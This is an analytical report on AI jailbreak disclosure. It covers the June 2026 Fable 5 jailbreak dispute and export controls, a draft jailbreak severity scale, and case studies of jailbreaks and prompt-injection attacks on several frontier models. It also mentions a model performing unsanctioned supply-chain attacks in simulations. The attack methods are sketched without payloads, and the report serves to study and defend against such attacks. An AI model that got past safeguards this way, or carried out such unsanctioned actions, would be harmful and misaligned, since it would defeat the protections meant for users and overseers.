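| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The grades are useful for broad comparisons of companies' practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, and that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. xAI got a better grade than Alibaba for risk assessment but a worse one overall, so the risk assessment column is more useful to readers interested in testing.

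Even that column partly measures disclosure. Reviewers can't give much credit for tests they don't know about, so an F may mean that a company tested little, published little, or both. The grades predate Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, and Moonshot isn't among the nine companies. The three leaders all got a C+ for risk assessment, so the grades don't distinguish between them.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Developers can change their disclosure practices just as easily where no law requires them.

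### Which details developers have reason to withhold

Developers withhold information about red-teaming mainly because it could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Under a set of safety commitments signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share more with trusted parties such as their governments. Fortune (2025) described these terms when critics accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

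The first reason clearly applies to working jailbreaks, near misses and the exact points at which a classifier reacts. It can also apply to the wording of internal policies and test tasks, since an attacker could use them to find requests that are only just permitted. It also applies to weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, for which a sensible compromise is to share the details with a government institute and publish only a summary.

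The same reason doesn't seem to justify withholding the version tested, the dates, the number of testers or the hours they worked. An attacker can't do much with the fact that two specialists spent 74 hours on a model. Effort figures could encourage someone to try, especially if testers succeeded quickly, but developers can publish them without revealing the method, as OpenAI did when it reported that UK AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6. Developers can also describe the testers' access in general terms, such as whether they saw classifier labels, without publishing any labels.

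Some success criteria are safer to publish than others. A full grading rubric for a biological weapons task might contain dangerous information because it lists what a good answer includes, but the rule that a universal jailbreak must work on three quarters of the tasks reveals nothing dangerous. A developer can publish that rule, the number of tasks and who did the grading while keeping the tasks private.

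Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding training methods or a classifier's design than for withholding the length of a test. It may also be a reason to withhold the names of outside firms if their contracts require confidentiality, but the developer writes or agrees to those contracts. Without naming a firm, the developer could still describe its experience and say whether it had previously broken similar safeguards.

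Keeping jailbreaks secret protects open-weight models less, because anyone with the weights can privately try as many attacks as they like or fine-tune the model instead. But publishing a working jailbreak still lowers the skill an attack requires, and the developer can't block it on copies already downloaded. FAR.AI reported that one fixed string worked widely, which warns users without their needing the string itself.

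California's law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This helps readers distinguish a deliberate redaction from a gap. The law has no such rule for details the developer never included, so a document can omit the hours spent on red-teaming, the testers' access and the success criteria without explanation.

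## The Fable 5 jailbreak reports of June 2026

In the days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the company faced two separate claims that someone had gotten past the model's safeguards: a public post by an anonymous hacker and a private report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The US government acted on Amazon's report, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

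| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Within about a day | A hacker claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic denies |
| June 11 | Amazon shares its report with US officials |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
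| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

People sometimes confuse the two claims. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) names the hacker's post as the immediate cause of the government's order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic both trace the order to Amazon's report. The post may still have added to the alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials were concerned about Amazon's findings and those of another researcher, whom it doesn't name.

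### The public claim

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny claimed to have gotten useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted several screenshots as support, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

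Anthropic replied that the post didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems. It accepted that people can coax a model into continuing after a refusal, and called this a longstanding weakness of nearly all large language models. But the classifiers that protect against the most dangerous misuse are separate from the model, so persuading the model doesn't turn them off. Anthropic also examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

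This denial is plausible because Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers after the classifiers blocked Fable 5, in which case the screenshots would only show that the safeguards had worked. But Anthropic was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as making bioweapons or carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, and this standard may leave out psychological manipulation. Anthropic also counts the model's safety training among its safeguards, and if the screenshots are genuine, Pliny got past that training, which matters most for harms that have no classifier of their own.

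To settle the dispute, outsiders would need full transcripts that show which model wrote each answer. Screenshots aren't enough, and Anthropic hasn't published its analysis of the examples.

Hall describes a more systematic test by 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI systems, which tried its whole catalog of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the day of release. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall expected the number to rise, because the suspension had cut the testing short. He doesn't give the size of the catalog, what counted as success, or whether any of the 11 got past the classifiers as well as the model's refusals. The drop from 91 to 11 is therefore more informative than the 11 alone, and suggests that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak with known methods than the two Opus models.

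### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, gave the most detailed outside account of Amazon's report. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source software with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it complied when the researchers made a different request, of a kind that defenders make every day. Over several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts for testing whether the flaws had been fixed.

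Anthropic describes the results a little differently. It says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, for one of them, produced code that demonstrated how to exploit it. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, and an attacker can learn from that script how to do the same.

Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same work. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only reached into its safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5.

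The comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers very little help. It is weaker evidence about whether the same method would have gotten Fable 5 to find much harder flaws, because the flaws in the comparison were simple enough for Haiku to exploit. Testing that would have required using the method on vulnerabilities that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic may have done this, but its post describes only the comparison on the flaws in Amazon's report.

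Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the report. Readers therefore don't know how many vulnerabilities Fable 5 found, how many attempts the researchers made, or how often the method worked. Amazon also declined to discuss what it had told the government.

### Why the government intervened

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that those five companies had also found the workaround. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Neither outlet names the five companies, so it isn't clear whether they had their own findings or were passing on concerns about Amazon's.

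The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no details. The written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

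Officials had a serious argument because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would effectively have Mythos 5. This is probably why an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) spoke of a company jailbreaking Mythos, although the dispute was about Fable's safeguards. Coinlive reports that David Sacks, the former White House lead adviser on AI, argued that Anthropic was responsible for fixing such a weakness because it had called Mythos a cyber weapon in need of regulation. An official who took Anthropic's warnings seriously, and then heard from a credible company that the safeguards had failed within three days, had good reason to want a pause while someone worked out how much the method could bypass.

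They also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's interview with a senior official, who called the controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

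The government's public case is weakest on the facts of the jailbreak. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Nothing published supports this, and both Anthropic and Moussouris contradict it. According to Anthropic, the order included no specific details of the security concern, and the government hasn't published a technical analysis since. An official also told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That reasoning makes sense if the government was worried about what the method might unlock next, but much less if it was worried about the outputs in the report, since several of those models could produce them.

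### What outside experts thought

Moussouris argued that the behavior wasn't a bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix flaws in code, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm they work. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at defense, and attackers can use foreign or open-weight models anyway.

Dozens of security professionals made a similar case in an open letter to the Commerce Department. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "are not uniquely good", and that people could reproduce the reported results with other commercial and open models. They also pointed out that the order didn't cover comparable OpenAI tools.

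The letter's account of the reported results appears correct, judging by Anthropic's comparison. Its broader claim is harder to accept because, in Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already selling. According to Moussouris, most of the signers hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need from AI than of what the researchers did.

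Others objected mainly to the process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepts that some export restrictions on AI may be justified, but told CyberScoop that they need clear rules and consistent standards. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law, because it restricted who could use a model rather than who could receive the technology. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the government needed a standing process for determining how severe a jailbreak is, but took no side on the severity of this one.

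Such a process might have resolved much of the disagreement within days. The government and its critics were partly answering different questions. Officials asked what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed completely, while the critics asked what Amazon's researchers had obtained. A third party with the report and both models could have tested how close the researchers' method came to a complete failure of the safeguards.

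### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic maintained that the finding was minor, but it trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Like any result from retesting a known jailbreak, the figure is weak evidence of how the new classifier would perform against someone who changes the method. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or whether testers tried to adapt the method to the classifier.

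Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own comparison showed that Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The new classifier therefore probably made little difference to what a user could learn about those flaws. Its value depends on whether the method could have given users access to abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. The classifier prevented very little harm if Anthropic was right about the method, but it fixed an important weakness if the government was right.

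Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The favorable view of the old safeguards is notable because the department had just restricted the model over their supposed failure. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic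 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But CAISI hasn't published its results, so readers can't tell how long it tested, what access it had or what it would have counted as a failure.

Amazon also supported the return. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She said the new version didn't give adversaries significant new security capabilities. Amazon sells access to Fable 5, so it had a commercial reason to endorse the fix. It also had a commercial reason not to report the problem, which makes its original concern more credible.

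Herzog also wrote that the companies involved agreed that the most important purpose of these safeguards was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". That goal is narrower than blocking every request to find a flaw. Two months later, Anthropic moved further in this direction by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking it from developing exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5, partly because of this change. Most of what Amazon's researchers reported in June would therefore probably have been permitted in September, though the exploit demonstration would not have been.

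### Universal jailbreaks since June

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model, though expert testers were still trying. It also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

No confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public since then. FAR.AI didn't find one with its automated attacks. Anthropic's September claim to have found no critical-severity jailbreak also covers Fable 5 and Opus 5, but it doesn't rule out a universal one. In its September system card, Anthropic describes jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

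An attacker who found a universal jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence that no easy-to-use universal jailbreak has spread widely, because Anthropic, its competitors and the press would probably have noticed.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, which contributed to the trouble in June. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

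An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or attack types |
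| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Assessors can raise the initial level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix it soon, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is CJS-0.

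Capability gain matters more than the other axes. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. The gain is measured against the tools that exist at the time, so the same output can get a lower score later.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, and the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. A jailbreak that led to the same finding today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

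If Anthropic's account is accurate, both June findings would also be CJS-0. Anthropic says that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report and that Pliny's genuine examples contained only public information.

### Does the scale define failures away?

Measuring harm against what attackers can already do is sensible. If a jailbreak gives people something they could get from a free model in a minute, fixing it won't make anyone much safer and may block legitimate work. Developers also need a way to decide which reports to handle first. CNAS, which doesn't sell a model, proposed its own four-axis scale a few days before Anthropic published the CJS draft. That scale also rates a jailbreak as less dangerous if it unlocks only what is already available.

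The scale could still be used to dismiss real problems, mainly because of how the capability gain is measured. An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak will often demonstrate it on something simple and then report it, as a responsible person should. If the assessor scores only that demonstration, the gain may be zero, and the scoring ends before anyone considers how broad the method is. A serious jailbreak could then get the lowest rating because the researcher stopped early. Assessors can avoid this by trying the method on harder tasks before scoring the gain as zero.

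The baseline also rises whenever a company releases a stronger model, so jailbreaks of its competitors' models become less severe on this scale, even if attackers as a whole are becoming more capable. Each company could truthfully say that its model added little to what the others already offered. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, but not for judging whether the overall risk is acceptable.

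A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, as happens with most jailbreaks that hired testers find before a release. This is reasonable for judging the immediate danger, since nobody else has the method yet. But it also makes a jailbreak found in private testing less likely to reach the critical level, unless the assessor raises the score. A system card's report of no critical-severity jailbreak before release is therefore less impressive than the same result would be after months of public use.

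Who scores a jailbreak matters at least as much as which axes they use. In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and announced that the finding was minor, while losing business every day Fable 5 was offline. Its conclusion may well have been correct, and CAISI's view of the old safeguards gives it some support. CNAS suggests a better arrangement, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations of it and test it on models across the industry. They could then publish a severity rating without revealing the method.

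Developers should also report separately whether a safeguard failed and how much harm the failure could do. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 refused a request but did much the same work when the researchers asked differently, so the safeguards let through something they were set to block. CJS-0 may be a fair rating of the harm, but that rating alone doesn't show that the researchers got past the safeguards.

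## Whether later jailbreaks show gaps in scope or failures of effort

A jailbreak found after release doesn't by itself show that the red-teaming was careless. Testers may never have tried that kind of attack because the harm or the attack surface was out of scope, in which case the developer needs to test more broadly. They may also have tried it and missed the weakness, which means the tests need to be better. A fix may have failed to remove the weakness, a later update may have introduced it, or the developer may have known about it and released the model anyway. Readers can often narrow down the cause by comparing the jailbreak with the system card.

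### Six questions about a later jailbreak

Before deciding what explains a reported jailbreak, a reader should check that it is genuine. This may require full transcripts that identify which model wrote each answer, as the dispute over Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5 showed. The reader can then use the questions below to find the most likely explanation.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
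| Was the harm in scope? | Scope gap | Go on |
| Was the attack surface in scope? | Scope gap | Go on |
| Did testers attack this version? | Later change, if the weakness arrived after testing | Go on |
| Did testers have at least the attacker's access and time? | Missed finding, probably because the test was too weak | Missed finding, despite a fair test |
| Would the finding meet the stated success criterion? | The card's claim still stands, though the weakness may matter | The finding counts against the claim |
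| Had the card already disclosed such a weakness? | Keep the earlier answer | Accepted risk if the developer left it open, incomplete fix if it reported a fix |

More than one explanation can apply to the same jailbreak. If a jailbreak of an updated model also works on the version that testers attacked, the update didn't cause the problem.

A jailbreak can also depend on a technique that didn't exist when the testers worked. CNAS cites a January 2026 result in which 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's defenses. The next month, UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If someone used that method to break a system tested in January, the testers would have missed a weakness, but it would be unfair to blame their effort.

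A risk should count as accepted only if the developer disclosed it specifically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. If a general warning like that were enough, every later jailbreak would be an accepted risk. The card also reports that the agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while an older OpenAI agent refused 98%. If a user had later gotten the agent to make such a transfer, it would have been fair to call that an accepted risk.

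### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the likeliest explanation for each case and the information that would do most to settle it.

| Case | Likeliest explanation | Confidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | Missed finding at the edge of the scope | Medium | OpenAI's instructions to its outside testers |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | No verdict | – | The model's name and the scope of xAI's tests |
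| Five-minute jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro | Missed finding or accepted risk | Low | Full transcripts, graded by a specialist |
| Extreme persuasion by Gemini 3 Pro | Scope gap | Low to medium | Google's policy and tests for such requests |
| Old jailbreak on DeepSeek V4-Pro | Incomplete fix or accepted risk | Medium | Whether DeepSeek knew about the jailbreak |
| Jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scope gap | Low | Any jailbreak tests that Moonshot ran |

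#### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, browses websites and runs code for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the agent and later red-teamed the released product. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

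CAISI's team first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This attack targeted the user, unlike a jailbreak, but the same questions about scope and effort apply. The harm was in scope because OpenAI's card describes prompt injections that steal data or make the agent do things the user never intended. Several cybersecurity organizations tested for such injections before launch.

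It is harder to tell whether the attack surface was in scope. The testing focused on injections that could extract data, while CAISI's attack also needed conventional software flaws in the product. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the organizations spent, what access they had or what counted as success, and it withheld details of their attacks to avoid helping others repeat them.

OpenAI had disclosed part of the weakness. On its own, the model resisted 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch private data and send it out through the visual browser, compared with 75% for the older agent. A careful reader would have known that a web page could often mislead the agent, but not that an attacker could then take over the session.

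CAISI's attack was most likely within the scope of the testing but missed, since OpenAI had named the harm and brought in security specialists to look for it. If OpenAI told them to test only how the model handled injected text, the attack would have been outside the scope.

Another finding about the same product is more clearly a scope gap. On August 4, 2025, the security company Aurascape reported to OpenAI that it could manipulate the temporary cloud workspace where the agent runs code. Aurascape says the flaw could have let users bypass safeguards but didn't affect customer data, and that OpenAI has patched it. OpenAI's human red-teaming covered only biological risk and prompt injection, and tampering by users with their own workspace is neither. The account comes from a company press release, so it is hard to judge how serious the flaw was.

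#### The report to xAI

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

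The essay doesn't name the model, so a reader can't compare the jailbreak with a particular model card. Safety testing often covers chemical weapons, so xAI could plausibly have tested the model for them and missed the jailbreak, but it may not have tested for them. xAI's lack of a reply doesn't prove that it ignored the jailbreak, because it could have fixed the problem without answering.

The explanation for a jailbreak can change once someone reports it. If xAI read the message and left the weakness open, it would have been accepting a known risk, even if chemical weapons had been out of scope at first.

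xAI's safeguards were still weak the following summer. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated that an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would need only $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested, and $24 for one that worked in cyber. The researchers tested a newer model with their own attacks, so this doesn't show that Barton-Cooper's jailbreak still worked.

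#### Two findings about Gemini 3 Pro

Aim Intelligence, a red-teaming startup in Seoul, announced in late 2025 that it had jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) reports that this took five minutes and that the model gave detailed instructions for creating the smallpox virus and guides to making explosives. Gizbot notes that the team published neither its prompts nor its full results. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the instructions were accurate enough to help anyone.

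If the jailbreak took five minutes, any serious red team had more time than the attackers did. Biological weapons were probably in scope, and if so, either Google's testers missed the weakness or Google knew about it and released the model anyway. But the five minutes might cover only the final attempt, after much longer preparation.

FAR.AI's comparison makes the claim somewhat more believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next version, cost less than $300 to break.

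*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

The researchers didn't use a jailbreak, so there was no safeguard for them to get past. Most likely, Google had not trained or tested the model for this kind of request, which would be a scope gap. But it may instead have considered such requests and decided to allow them.

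#### Two open-weight models

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek V4-Pro in May 2026 found that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have discovered this with a simple regression test, so a lack of effort is a better explanation than a gap in scope, unless the company had left jailbreaks out of its testing. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek had tried to fix the weakness or had knowingly left it in place.

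Five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short, reusable piece of text, it complied with up to 99.4%.

The 0.3% figure alone would have made Kimi look extremely safe. Moonshot's filtering of the training data limits what the model can do but doesn't make it more likely to refuse. If Moonshot's own testing also focused on capability, that testing had a gap in scope. But the company may have tested Kimi against jailbreaks without publishing the results.

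The 99.4% doesn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. Filtering might make some of the cyber answers less useful.

#### GPT-6 Astra

No confirmed jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra appears to have become public since OpenAI released the model in September 2026. On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The finding is about alignment, so it doesn't show whether a user can get past the safeguards against misuse.

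If a jailbreak appears, readers will need to check which product it affects. OpenAI updated Astra's card on September 29 to cover dots, always-on agents that use the model. A jailbreak that works only on dots might result from a later change, while one that works on Astra in ordinary chat would more likely be one that testers missed.

The significance of a later jailbreak also depends on whether it gets past the full product. OpenAI has already disclosed that Astra without its other safeguards fails to refuse some cyber jailbreaks, so another example would add little. A jailbreak that also defeated the classifiers would be important.

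### How much of this scope explains

Gaps in scope may well explain many of the jailbreaks people post publicly. Developers concentrate their expert red-teaming on a few catastrophic harms, while the public can try anything. OpenAI's human red-teamers covered two risk areas for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can shop, send messages and work with a user's files. Even if its safeguards were equally good everywhere, most later failures would probably fall outside those two areas.

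Some public claims probably fit this pattern, such as the claim that Gemini 3 Pro will argue for extreme causes. Another is Pliny's claim to have gotten Fable 5 to help with psychological manipulation, a harm that Anthropic's expert testers didn't concentrate on.

But scope doesn't explain the most serious findings by expert testers. UK AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. OpenAI had chosen the test requests, so they were clearly in scope.

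The biology tests of ChatGPT Agent also found many problems in an area that OpenAI had made a priority. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed each one before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven.

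UK AISI continued this work after the agent's release. OpenAI says that by September 2025 the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including some on configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. The earlier count of seven was of attacks, not reports, so it isn't clear how many of the later problems were new. Still, a thorough test in a high-priority area had missed some problems.

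OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testing and given the institute access to internal information, advantages that real attackers lacked. Toward the end, the institute's universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing one. More effort by OpenAI had therefore made the same area much harder to attack.

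FAR.AI's comparison is further evidence that investment matters. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. Some attacks that worked on other models used parts anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, defenses already existed for every class of weakness FAR.AI found.

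UK AISI's specialists often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Grok's and Gemini's developers had neglected known attacks than that the other two models were secure.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies reported only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed improvements in resistance mainly to investment in safeguards.

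#### When a narrow scope saves effort

Scope and effort aren't fully separate, because a developer decides how much testing to do partly by deciding what to leave out. A developer can keep a bad result out of its model card by not testing the area where it expects one. If a jailbreak later turns up in that area, it is accurate to call it a gap in scope, but that doesn't excuse the developer.

A reader can judge a later jailbreak by whether the harm was foreseeable and whether competitors had already dealt with it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards similarly includes only defenses that other developers already use. By this test, Google has a weak excuse for Gemini 3 Pro's extreme persuasion, since rival models almost always refused. OpenAI has a better excuse for CAISI's attack, which combined methods from two fields in a new way and at first seemed impossible even to the people who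 developed it.

The available evidence suggests that gaps in scope explain many casual public claims of jailbreaks, but not most successful attacks by specialists. This explanation deserves particular skepticism when the developer itself calls the harm catastrophic.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

Many jailbreak findings never become public, so counting the public ones can't show how often gaps in scope are the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and that OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

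These confidentiality terms mostly hide in-scope findings, because the bounties pay for those. Suppose researchers find ten serious jailbreaks inside the declared scope and ten outside it. If confidentiality hides eight of the in-scope jailbreaks and two of the others, the public will see two in-scope jailbreaks and eight out-of-scope ones. Scope gaps will seem to account for 80% of the serious jailbreaks when they actually account for 50%.

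Confidentiality also makes it hard to compare companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programs or have no such program. A researcher who jailbreaks one of their models has no confidentiality agreement to sign and may publish the result. The same researcher might report a Claude or GPT jailbreak through a bounty and never publish it. This could make OpenAI and Anthropic look safer than they are, though both also did better in FAR.AI's comparison.

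Developers usually grade jailbreak reports themselves, often against rubrics that researchers can't see. A company that has advertised its model's resistance to attack has a reason to give a jailbreak a low grade, which can keep it out of the company's statistics. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes that developers listen to his organization but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

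Some researchers may not report what they find, because trying to get harmful output can violate a developer's usage policy and the legal protections for security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Criminals have even more reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

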